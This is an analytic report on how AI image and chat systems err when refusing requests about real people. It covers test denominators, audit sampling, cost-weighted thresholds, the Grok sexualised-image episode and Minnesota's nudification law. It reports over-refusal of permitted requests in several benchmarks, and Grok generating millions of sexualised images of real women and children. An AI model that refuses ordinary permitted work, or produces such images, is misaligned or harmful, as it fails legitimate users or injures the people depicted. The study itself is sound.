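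The overall average also hid a much worse result for Google Image Search. This service received 0.03% of the requests, so a random sample of 1,826 would on average have contained about half of one. The researchers therefore drew a separate sample of 1,732 image requests, and 70.2% of those raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests in this sample, all probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the figure was 36.8%. The overall average would badly mislead an uploader about how likely an image request is to be sound, and the 70.2% would also be fairly misleading.

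### What Google refused to remove

Google Search publishes the outcome of the requests it receives, which looks like a more current measure. Of the five billion or so addresses that rights holders reported in 2025, TorrentFreak found that Google had:

| Outcome | Share of reported addresses |
|---|---|
| Removed the address from its results | about 54% |
| Found that the address was not in its index, and blocked it from appearing later | about 35% |
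| Already received a report of the same address | about 8% |
| Taken no action | about 3% |

Google takes no action when it spots a problem with a request, so the 3% figure excludes mistakes that Google missed. According to TorrentFreak, Google is good at spotting errors when the targeted site has a sizeable audience and reputation, such as Wikipedia or *The New York Times*. A wrongful request against an obscure blog is more likely to succeed, and it then appears in the table as a removal. The 3% may also include valid requests that Google wrongly turned down.

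The 3% refusal rate also depends on which reports are counted. Duplicates and addresses that Google had not indexed required no decision about a live search result. Google refused 3 out of every 57 of the remaining reports, or about 5%. The company Link-Busters sent more than 3.2 billion of all the reports, mostly against sites that distribute pirated books, and TorrentFreak describes its accuracy as good. If none of the refusals concerned Link-Busters' reports, Google refused about 8% of the reports from other senders.

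### The denominators in AI safety tests

AI developers rarely receive complaints that could give even a rough measure of errors. When a system refuses a prompt, the user may just reword it or give up, and a person shown in a harmful picture may never find out that it exists. Developers therefore rely more on tests, where choosing the denominator for an error rate causes similar difficulties.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts meant to break its rules. For one version of the model, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe image that the filters would have let through to the user. The rate was 1.41% for the other version and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

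The 1.09% is a share of all prompts, including the 77% that produced a safe image without being blocked. The filters blocked another 21.9%. If every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe image, about 23% of prompts needed blocking, and the filters missed nearly one in twenty of those. In the category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, religious satire and other subjects, 1.64% of prompts produced an unsafe image, and by the same calculation the filters missed about 6% of the prompts they needed to block.

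OpenAI gives no refusal rate for permissible requests to Images 2.5, but it did publish such rates for the image generator that it released in March 2025. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts from outside testers who had tried to defeat the safeguards, with synthetic conversations, and with prompts that reflected real-world use. The results below include refusals by the chat model as well as by the filters around it:

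| Source of the prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The same system had an over-refusal rate of 17.0% on one set of prompts and 0.7% on another. Testers looking for weaknesses write requests close to the boundary of what the policy allows, which ordinary users mostly don't do. Both figures are accurate, so a developer that wanted to look permissive could quote the 0.7% and a critic could quote the 17.0%. But neither is a rate for requests about real people, which may be near the boundary more often than requests for pictures of animals.

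It is also unclear whether OpenAI divided the number of over-refusals by all the prompts or only by the permissible ones. The overall results do not include the number of permissible prompts in each set. If half of the outside testers' prompts were permissible and OpenAI divided by all the prompts, the system refused 28.8% of the permissible ones.

The same card contains a more direct measure for one kind of request about people. At launch the system would not edit realistic pictures of children, so a classifier had to judge whether an uploaded picture showed a child or an adult. It correctly classified only 77.6% of 919 realistic pictures of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children, so many of the other 206 pictures would probably have led to refusals that the policy did not require. For example, a young-looking woman could have been refused a new background for her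 own portrait.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports test results for the output filters on the company's video generator. In tests of sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters let through 97.6% of the benign items and wrongly blocked the other 2.4%. For sexual content without a likeness, they wrongly blocked 3.8%. The presence of a likeness therefore did not make the filters more prone to over-refusal in this test.

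The 2.4% covers much less than it may seem to. OpenAI built the test from adversarial prompts and measured only the filters that check finished videos, so it excludes anything that an earlier filter stopped. The figure also concerns sexual content, not requests for news or satire. Most importantly, Sora 2 at its launch blocked all videos of real people except users who had agreed to appear through a special feature. A teacher who asked for a video of a prime minister at a lectern would have been refused every time, but the 2.4% would not include those refusals because OpenAI's policy required them.

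### Auditing a random sample

A developer can measure its errors in real use much as Urban and colleagues did, by drawing cases at random and having people judge them. Suppose that reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen refusals of requests about real people, and find that 300 should have gone through. The estimate is that 30% of refusals are wrong. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the usual 95% margin of error is

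1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here comes to 2.8 percentage points. The true share is probably between 27% and 33%, whether the developer refused fifty thousand requests that month or fifty million.

This gives the precision of the refusals, about 70%. It doesn't give the chance that a legitimate request fails, or the number of harmful requests that succeed. For those the developer also needs a random sample of permitted outputs and a count of both groups. Suppose the system received 10 million requests about real people and refused 100,000 of them. Reviewers check 1,000 of the permitted outputs and find 2 that the system should have stopped. The estimates are then:

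| | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 30% of 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful requests permitted | 0.2% of 9.9 million | 19,800 |
| False positive rate | 30,000 / 9.91 million | 0.3% |
| Recall | 70,000 / 89,800 | 78% |

The estimate for recall is very uncertain. Finding 2 harmful items in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so recall could be anywhere from 50% to 97%. Harmful outputs are so rare among permitted ones that a simple random sample catches too few of them. The developer could check many more outputs, or sample more heavily from those the classifier nearly refused and adjust the totals to account for this. It would still need to sample some of the other permitted outputs, because the classifier may permit harmful ones with high confidence.

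The sample must include refusals from every layer of the system. If a filter stops a request before any picture exists, reviewers must judge the request alone or generate the picture in a secure setting. The log must also show when the system substituted a safer picture. The developer should report results by user as well as by request, because one user who submits the same prompt many times can skew the results, as one sender did with the Image Search figures.

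Reviewers need a written standard and a check on whether they agree with each other. Urban and colleagues trained their reviewers, gave them a detailed handbook and regularly compared their decisions. Reviewers of AI refusals would do better to judge each case by two standards, the developer's own policy and one written by outsiders, because the developer's policy may be unreasonable. Some cases will remain undecidable, such as when nobody can tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed to the edit. If 300 of 1,000 refusals are clearly wrong and 80 are undecidable, the developer can report an error rate of 30% to 38% instead of counting the 80 as correct. People outside the company should choose the sample or at least verify how it was chosen, since a developer could improve its figures by leaving out awkward cases.

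The main drawback of this review is the loss of privacy. To decide whether a refusal was right, a reviewer may have to read a conversation about a stalker, or look at a photograph of a colleague whom the user asked the system to undress. The user may have agreed to some review of conversations, but the colleague has not. The developer must also keep material that it might otherwise delete, and a store of refused requests about real people would be valuable to a blackmailer. Reviewing the sample of permitted outputs mostly exposes people who did nothing wrong.

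Copyright notices raise a milder form of the problem. Some services that host users' uploads told Urban and colleagues that they hesitated to publish the notices they received because doing so would expose users who had only been accused. An AI developer can publish totals without the underlying cases, limit the sample to what the estimate requires, and delete it after a second reviewer has checked the decisions. Removing names and blurring faces protects people further but sometimes removes information the reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a request concerns a senator or the senator's teenage daughter if the name is blacked out.

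Asking users for permission first would be less intrusive, but people who make embarrassing requests would probably decline, so the sample would no longer be random. Outsiders can avoid using private conversations by writing their own prompts, as the Content ID auditors uploaded their own videos. But then they choose the mix of requests, and OpenAI's results of 0.7% and 17.0% show how much that choice can matter.

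## Where to set the threshold for refusing

An audit can show a developer how many mistakes of each kind its system makes, but not which kind to prefer. Most refusal classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system starts to refuse. Lowering this threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies greatly among requests about real people.

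### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a request is impermissible, given the information available to the system. Let C_FP be the loss from a false positive and C_FN the loss from a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

If the system refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it complies, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

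*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a wrongful refusal, so we can count a wrongful refusal as 1 and a miss as some multiple of that.

A user might upload a photograph of a woman and ask for a nude version. Making the picture without her consent may harm her for years, while refusing when she has consented deprives somebody of a picture. If the first error is 100 times worse than the second, the system should refuse whenever the probability that she has not consented is above 1/101, or about 1%.

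A user might ask what a city councillor did before entering politics. Even if the user plans to pester the councillor, the answer is probably on the council's website, so the system would add little to the harm. A wrongful refusal would leave a voter or reporter without an ordinary fact. If wrongly answering is half as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold for refusing is 1/1.5, or about 67%, so the system should answer unless the request is at least that likely to be impermissible.

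The ratios are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If the miss in the first case were 50 or 200 times as bad as the refusal, the threshold would be 2% or 0.5%. If the miss in the second case were exactly as bad as the refusal, the threshold would still be 50%.

A developer might compromise by setting a single threshold of 10% for all content about real people. The next table gives the expected loss from each decision for two doubtful requests.

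| Request | Probability that it is impermissible | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Better decision | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image | 5% | 0.95 | 5 | Refuse | Comply |
| Biographical question | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | Comply | Refuse |

Any single threshold for "content about real people" will be wrong for most of it, because mistakes about intimate images, fake press photographs, private telephone numbers and career summaries do such different amounts of harm. The developer should group requests by the harm they could do and set a threshold for each group. A profile of a private person's daily routine is biographical, like a career summary, but it could help a stalker find her, so its threshold should be much closer to the one for intimate images.

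The system can also choose a response between refusing and complying, such as adding a permanent label to a realistic video of a politician. Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the label removes 80% of the harm from a miss, and it harms a legitimate user a fifth as much as a refusal would. Without the label, the system should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With it, the least harmful policy on average is to comply fully below about 2.4%, add the label between 2.4% and 29%, and refuse above that. Many requests that the system would otherwise refuse can then go ahead with a label. A label helps less with a nude picture of a real woman, because saying that the picture is fake removes little of the harm to her.

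### How base rates change the decision

The rule requires the probability that a request is impermissible, and a classifier's score may not match it. A score that is accurate on a test set full of impermissible requests can greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use.

If a request's wording is 20 times as common among impermissible requests as among permissible ones, the request has a 95% probability of being impermissible on a test set split equally between the two. If only 0.5% of real requests are impermissible, the probability in real use is about 9%. A biographical question with that wording should be refused at 95% and answered at 9%. A request for an intimate image should be refused at either probability, because even 9% is far above the 1% threshold for such requests.

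The base rate also affects how many mistakes the system makes. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 are impermissible. With 95% recall, it catches 4,750 of them. If it refuses 1% of the 995,000 permissible requests, it makes 9,950 wrongful refusals, and its precision is 4,750 / 14,700, or about 32%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it makes 995 wrongful refusals, and its precision rises to about 83%.

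Whether 32% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The following table shows the total harm under the two ratios used earlier, with a wrongful refusal counted as 1 and all the requests treated as if they were of one kind.

| Filter | Wrongful refusals | Misses | Precision | Total cost for intimate images | Total cost for biographical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 5,000 | – | 500,000 | 2,500 |
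| 95% recall, 1% false positive rate | 9,950 | 250 | 32% | 34,950 | 10,075 |
| 95% recall, 0.1% false positive rate | 995 | 250 | 83% | 25,995 | 1,120 |
| 70% recall, 0.1% false positive rate | 995 | 1,500 | 78% | 150,995 | 1,745 |

A filter is better than none only if its precision, the share of its refusals that are correct, exceeds the threshold for that kind of request. The filter here has a precision of 32%, so about two in three of its refusals are wrong. It still cuts total harm by 93% for intimate images, where the threshold is 1%, but it does four times as much harm as no filter for biographical questions, where the threshold is 67%.

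Moving from the second row to the third requires a better classifier. A developer that only raises the threshold of its existing classifier will also lose some recall, and may end up with something like the last row. That is a large improvement for biographical questions, but it more than quadruples the harm from errors on intimate images.

### When the developer does not pay for both mistakes

These calculations count the cost to everyone affected. The company that sets the threshold has reason to count only what it pays itself.

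Copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to remove too much. A platform that loses its safe harbour risks damages of up to $150,000 for each work it wilfully infringed. If it removes a lawful video in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure, section 512 protects it from the uploader's claims, so the uploader suffers nearly all the harm from the mistake.

An AI developer may be in a similar position. If its chatbot refuses to describe a councillor's career, the user will probably reword the question or look elsewhere, and the developer loses almost nothing. If the chatbot answers and the councillor complains, the developer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit. But a developer can also have too little reason to refuse. When the victims of a harmful picture cannot find out who made it or cannot afford to sue, the developer pays for very little of the harm and may profit from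 users who want such pictures.

The thresholds below apply if a developer bears 5% of the harm from a wrongful refusal and varying shares of the harm from a miss.

| Request | Whose costs count | Wrongful refusal | Miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical question | Everyone affected | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Biographical question | The developer, if it pays for the whole miss | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% |
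| Intimate image | Everyone affected | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Intimate image | The developer, if victims can rarely sue | 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Intimate image | The developer, if it pays for the whole miss | 0.05 | 100 | 0.05% |

By minimising its own costs, the same company could therefore refuse too many biographical questions and too few requests for intimate images, without being careless about either. Making it pay in full for the harm it allows would lower the 33% threshold too far, to below 1%, because the company would still pay for only a twentieth of its wrongful refusals.

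Competition may reduce this problem. Someone whose chatbot refuses a harmless question can try another chatbot in a minute, whereas a musician who wants YouTube's audience has few alternatives. However, most people do not change services over one refused question, and if every developer faces similar lawsuits, other chatbots may refuse the same question.

### Tests of refusals about people

Few tests measure how often AI systems refuse harmless requests about people. An early one was XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 to find chatbots that refuse safe prompts because they resemble dangerous ones. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, two of which concern privacy. One asks for public information about public figures, and the other asks for private information about fictional characters. A chatbot that reacts to the word "address" without checking whose address it is could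 fail both.

Llama 2, a Meta model of the time, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, but that figure is an average over ten prompt types, not the rate for privacy questions. Neither privacy type covers living people who aren't public figures, such as the surgeon or the neighbour in the harder cases.

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured how well image generators depict cultures from around the world, and incidentally found a high refusal rate. Its test set had 300 cultural items from 64 countries, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, produced images for only 33.5% of the prompts in the "People" category.

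So about two-thirds of those prompts produced no image, although the researchers had written them to test cultural knowledge, not to provoke a refusal. Under OpenAI's blanket rule against depicting public figures, these refusals were not necessarily errors, but a user who wanted the picture still would not have received it.

Both results are now out of date. OpenAI has dropped the blanket rule, and current models judge context much better than Llama 2 did. But developers publish very little about how often current models refuse permissible requests about people.

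The most recent test of refusals about people is in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), which studied SteerViT, a visual encoder. A visual encoder is a model that turns a picture into data other software can use. The user gives SteerViT a picture and a phrase such as "the red car", and it marks the matching part of the picture, but it does not chat or draw.

The researchers showed SteerViT pictures of four people doing visible jobs and used 72 prompts. The model should answer "the police officer" if one is visible and decline "the pizza" if there is no pizza. It should always decline "the criminal", because nobody can tell from a person's appearance whether they have committed a crime. SteerViT could not decline any prompt, because it divides 100% of its attention among the parts of the picture and so always picks something out, including a person for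 "the criminal".

SteerViT's refusal scores barely distinguished prompts it should decline from prompts it should answer. Its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt the model should decline gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen prompt it should answer. Two other models, SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, did decline words such as "criminal", but only by also declining visible jobs, which is over-refusal.

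Azizi and colleagues then added an option to select nothing and trained the model to use it. The new version, SafeSteer, scored 0.997 and did not wrongly decline any visible person or job in the test. With the threshold set at 0.5, it declined 99.8% of the sensitive words it had trained on, but only 62% of sensitive words that were new to it. Yet its AUROC on new words, including absent objects, was 0.998, so it ranked the new prompts almost perfectly but gave many of the sensitive ones scores below 0.5. A lower threshold would probably have caught most of them with few wrongful refusals.

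This small test of one model is not direct evidence of how often ChatGPT or an image generator refuses, but it illustrates two mistakes that any developer could make. One is to use 0.5 as the threshold because it is the midpoint of the scale. The other is to treat the model's doubt about its answer as the probability that the request is impermissible. A model asked to select "the criminal" can have high confidence in its choice, but it should still decline to select anyone.

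### What happened when Grok refused too little

Grok is a chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, users had it produce very large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had clashed with Musk before, estimated the total at three million, including 23,000 of children, according to All Rise News.

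The estimate covered 11 days. Testimony quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the same totals, which amount to about 190 sexualised images a minute and an image of a child every 41 seconds. According to the testimony, about 65% of the images users created with the tool were sexualised.

That share is far higher than the 0.5% assumed above. If 65% of requests are impermissible, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision above 99%. The true share may have been lower, because some of the images may have shown invented people or consenting adults, and "sexualised" is a broader category than "nude". But even if only 20% of requests had been impermissible, precision would have been 96%. The risk of refusing too many legitimate requests would therefore not have been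 a good reason for a developer to let such images through.

Some of these images were permitted rather than missed by a filter. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that Grok's "spicy mode" had allowed users to create explicit content. If a developer's policy permits an image, the developer will not count it as a false negative in its own tests, however much the image harms the person it shows.

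The evidence of harm comes mostly from people in such pictures. Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. He got one of the original pictures, a family photograph, from a private Facebook account. One of the women missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped to find the other victims. Another was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know who had the pictures. This happened in 2024, and the women did not blame Grok. Their testimony still helps explain why a miss might count as much as 100 wrongful refusals, since the women cannot get the pictures back and a user who is wrongly refused can ask again.

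The threshold rule may understate the danger because it treats each request separately. Once one user finds wording that avoids a refusal, many others can copy it, so a single gap can lead to thousands of misses.

After governments around the world protested, xAI announced in January that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothing. It also said it would block such edits in places where they were illegal. In the lawsuit described below, the company reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI was catching many offenders, but not how many it missed.

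The company has since borne some of the cost. Five children brought a class action in California, two families sued in Arkansas, and a British member of parliament sued over fake images that users had made of her. SpaceX, which owns xAI, set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI has also sued users whom it accuses of evading its safeguards. The claims against xAI gave it a strong financial reason to refuse more requests, but only after the images had been made.

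### Minnesota's law and the problem of consent

Minnesota decided to put more of the cost on developers. Its law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, passed the two houses by 132–1 and 65–0 and took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids the owner of a website, app or other service to let a user "nudify" a picture, or to do so on the user's behalf. Two conditions define the term:

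1. The new picture shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show.
2. The result looks real enough to convince a reasonable viewer that the body part is that person's own.

A company can owe up to $500,000 for each violation, and the person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill. It makes no exception for cases where the person consented to the picture or the company tried in good faith to prevent it. Most other laws on such images, including the federal Take It Down Act, punish users or require platforms to remove the images, and do not make the toolmaker liable for creating them.

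xAI sued on 27 July. It accepted that the state may ban the distribution of fake nude pictures of people who have not agreed to them, but argued that the law restricts far more speech than that. Minnesota answered that existing laws had not stopped the images, and that dealing with them only after somebody shares them is like putting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. It also argued that more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures, so they cannot rely on suing that person.

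The two sides disagree about four features of the law.

Minnesota counts the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as intimate, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI objects that people routinely show some of these in public. The state replies that a swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to do so, but a fully clothed man whom an AI system puts in a Speedo has not. This is a good answer when the man objects to the picture, but it is less convincing when a customer wants to see himself in a swimsuit before he buys it.

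xAI gives the example of a satirist who depicts a politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says the law exempts parody because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But Minnesota also says the satirist could make the picture in Photoshop, an alternative the satirist wouldn't need if the exemption always applied. The exemption may not always apply, because a photorealistic joke can be obviously untrue and still show a realistic chest.

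Liability does not depend on fault, so a company that has tried hard to block these pictures can owe the same maximum penalty as one that advertises them. Minnesota argues that xAI plainly knows how to identify abuse on its service and has failed to stop it. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that the case may settle what state of mind an AI company must have for a government to hold it liable.

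Suppose a legitimate edit is worth ten cents to the developer, and the state detects one violation in a thousand and imposes the maximum penalty of $500,000. The expected penalty for letting a violation through is then $500, so the developer should refuse whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A threshold this low could block a request to put a man from an office photograph into running shorts, because the edit might have a one-in-5,000 chance of showing his inner thigh. It would make little difference to requests to undress people, since almost all of them have far more than a 1% chance of producing a violation.

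There is some evidence of such caution. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. The state replied that the company could disable only the offending feature, so its losses would be small. If the state is right, few legitimate users would be affected. xAI also had an interest in making the law look burdensome.

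Minnesota's law covers a picture even if the person in it agreed to it or made it herself. Minnesota replies that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. It cites *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, a copyright case about the ban on breaking DVD encryption. The challengers said the ban would stop a teacher from extracting film clips for a lesson, and the court answered that she could play the DVD and fast-forward. The comparison works when another method gives the same result, but a customer who wants to see himself in a swimsuit before buying it cannot photograph himself wearing it.

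Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also worried about how much the law covers. In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Mike Masnick condemned nudification apps but called the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. He compared it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow and had clear exemptions.

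The courts have not yet decided who is right. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the new law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues.

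An exception for consent would not by itself let a careful developer accept many more requests. Even if nine out of ten people who asked for a nude edit had permission, each request would have a 10% chance of being impermissible, ten times the threshold, so the developer would have to refuse them all unless it could verify consent.

Developers can verify some requests. An identity check like the one for YouTube's likeness detection could bring the probability for an adult's edit of her own photograph below 1%. But the developer would then hold her identity document alongside intimate pictures, and a violent partner could force her to complete the check. Under Minnesota's law as written, a developer could also owe the same $500,000 even if it had verified her consent perfectly.

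## Whom the filters protect and whom they miss

Changing a filter's threshold does not protect people the filter cannot recognise. Content ID compares uploads with registered reference files, so it misses copies of an unregistered song at any threshold. An AI system that relies on a list of protected people similarly misses anyone who is not on the list.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 harmful requests about real people. Of these, 6,000 concern 1,000 celebrities who are on its list, and the other 4,000 concern 4,000 private people who are not. Writing *c* for the share of harmful requests that concern listed people, and *r* for the recall among those requests:

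overall recall = *c* × *r*

If the filter catches 95% of the requests about listed people, overall recall is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. Recall for the private people is zero. A developer that tested the filter only with names from the list would measure 95% and might work on the remaining 5%. Catching those would stop at most 300 more requests, while adding the private people to the list would stop about 3,800.

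### Who may use Content ID

In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak, while 295,531 requested removals through YouTube's public web form. Content ID users made an average of about 562,000 claims each that year, and form users obtained an average of about nine removals each. The number of rights holders with access to Content ID has fallen since the first half of 2023, when it was more than 8,900, according to a YouTube report cited by TorrentFreak (2024). YouTube regularly reviews whether partners still need the system and withdraws access from some.

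YouTube limits access to Content ID because, it warns, one invalid reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a false request through the web form affects a handful at most. In one case, a news channel registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own.

YouTube also finds more abuse where access is open. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers rejected about 6% of the removals requested through the web form as likely false assertions of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. This is a reasonable argument for checking people before giving them powerful tools. But the comparison includes only the abuse that reviewers recognised, and it leaves out Content ID, whose claims YouTube counts separately from removal requests.

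This caution makes it harder for small rights holders to protect their work. YouTube decides who needs a more powerful tool mainly from their history of valid removal requests, so a singer whose songs are often copied must first find and report many of the copies. If YouTube turns her down, she can apply again after 90 days. She can also hire a service provider to manage her works in Content ID. The Content ID audit found that major labels get better protection than independent ones, which suggests that these options don't give small rights holders equal protection.

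Many people with smaller catalogues can use the Copyright Match Tool instead. It searches for copies automatically, but the owner must request each removal. About 3.1 million channels had access to it at the end of 2023, roughly 400 times as many as had Content ID. YouTube can offer it so widely partly because a person looks at each match before anything happens to the video.

An AI developer can't easily copy that arrangement. YouTube uploads are usually public, so showing one to the person who may own the music reveals little, but letting people review AI requests about themselves would expose other users' private conversations. A list of protected people in an AI system would therefore probably trigger refusals automatically, like Content ID, and need similarly strict checks on who may join it.

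### What fourteen image models refused

The best recent measurement of uneven coverage in AI systems is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), from Sony's research arm, Sony AI. In March 2026, the researchers tested 14 image models with 1,809 text prompts about 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 116 fictional characters and 39 commercial logos. Each prompt either named the subject or only described it. The researchers recorded whether each model refused, and used a second AI model, the detector, to judge whether the resulting pictures contained anything recognisable.

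| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts that produced a recognisable subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three Stability AI models | about 1% each | 38–42% |
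| Three models that anyone can download | 0% | 34–44% |

Amazon's two models and Runway's refused about 80% of the prompts that named the subject. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a character. When prompts left out the name, the 14 models refused 7% to 8% of them on average. Excluding the three downloadable models, which never refused anything, the average was about 9% or 10%.

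A model that rarely refuses may still not draw what people ask for. DALL·E 3 refused 11% of prompts, yet it produced recognisable subjects about as rarely as models that refused three or four times as often. OpenAI's safety document for DALL·E 3 lists changing the user's prompt among its safeguards, and such a change could remove a celebrity from a picture without a refusal.

Protection for celebrities varied widely by company. Amazon's and Runway's models almost always refused to draw a named star, while Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused no more than about 5% of celebrity prompts of any kind. When the prompts described a celebrity without giving the name, the models refused 4% to 6% of the time on average and produced a recognisable likeness 7% to 8% of the time. The descriptions were often too general to identify anyone. One for Daniel Craig mentioned a tall, lean actor with short dark hair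 and blue eyes, which fits many men, so a model that drew someone else had not failed to protect Craig.

Hoag and colleagues found that the models refused prompts about more famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less famous ones. They had expected a much larger gap, because a developer that writes a list of blocked names will probably start with the best-known. The small gap is weak evidence that fame matters little. A language model chose the subjects, so even the "less mainstream" ones were well known enough for it to name, and the comparison mixes people with cartoon characters and logos. Results for the 46 celebrities don't show how the models would treat a town councillor or a plumber. The test also used only text prompts, whereas someone who wants a fake picture of a private person would probably start from a photograph.

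The refusal figures do not depend on the detector, because they come from error codes that the companies' systems returned. The codes show that content moderation stopped a request, but not which rule applied. The figures for recognisable subjects are less reliable, because the detector was right on only 67.7% of 14,809 human-labelled images, and answering "no" every time would have scored 53.5%. Its published scores imply that it found about 86% of the images that contained the subject and wrongly flagged about 48% of those that did not. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark's celebrity descriptions, since it flagged fewer than one in ten of them, but differences of a few points between models still mean little.

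Sony also has a commercial interest in the subject because it owns a film studio, a record company and many game characters, including Aloy, who is in the benchmark. It therefore has a reason to treat every recognisable picture as a problem, although it had almost no way to alter its competitors' error codes.

The larger limitation is that the benchmark doesn't include both permissible and impermissible versions of a request. Its prompts that name a person are all plain requests for "a depiction of" that person. Refusing a plain portrait of Julia Roberts is a false positive under a policy like OpenAI's, which allows many pictures of public figures, but correct under a policy that bans all pictures of celebrities. Amazon's near-total refusal of named celebrities could therefore be excellent protection or extreme over-refusal, and the benchmark results don't show which.

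### A rule for everyone

A developer can avoid a list by prohibiting certain uses of anyone's likeness. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The company's September 2026 safety document for Images 2.5 treats deceptive or sexual pictures of real people, famous or not, as violations.

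Nobody has to register for this protection or even know that it exists. It works best when the harm is visible in the picture, as with a fake nude of a neighbour.

Filters work less well when the harm depends on facts about the person. Thousands of articles cover a president's life, so a chatbot may have enough information to recognise a false claim that the president was convicted of fraud. It may find nothing about a school caretaker, which makes a false accusation against him harder to recognise. The same rule may therefore protect the caretaker less. OpenAI reports its image safety results by type of harm, not by type of person, so readers cannot tell from them whether its filters work equally well for well-known and unknown people.

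### An opt-out list

OpenAI's opt-out list dates from March 2025, when the company stopped trying to block all pictures of public figures. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang wrote that anyone OpenAI's models could depict should be able to decide whether to allow it, whatever their status. The company may also have had other motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from xAI, whose image generator had almost no restrictions, and to political pressure on AI companies to moderate less.

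The written policy was narrower than Jang's explanation. In July 2025, OpenAI offered the opt-out form to "public figures" who did not want its image generator to depict them. This limit made some sense for text prompts, because a model that has never learned a private person's face cannot draw it from her name. The September 2026 safety document describes the general rules against harmful pictures of real people but does not mention an opt-out, so it is unclear whether the list still operates.

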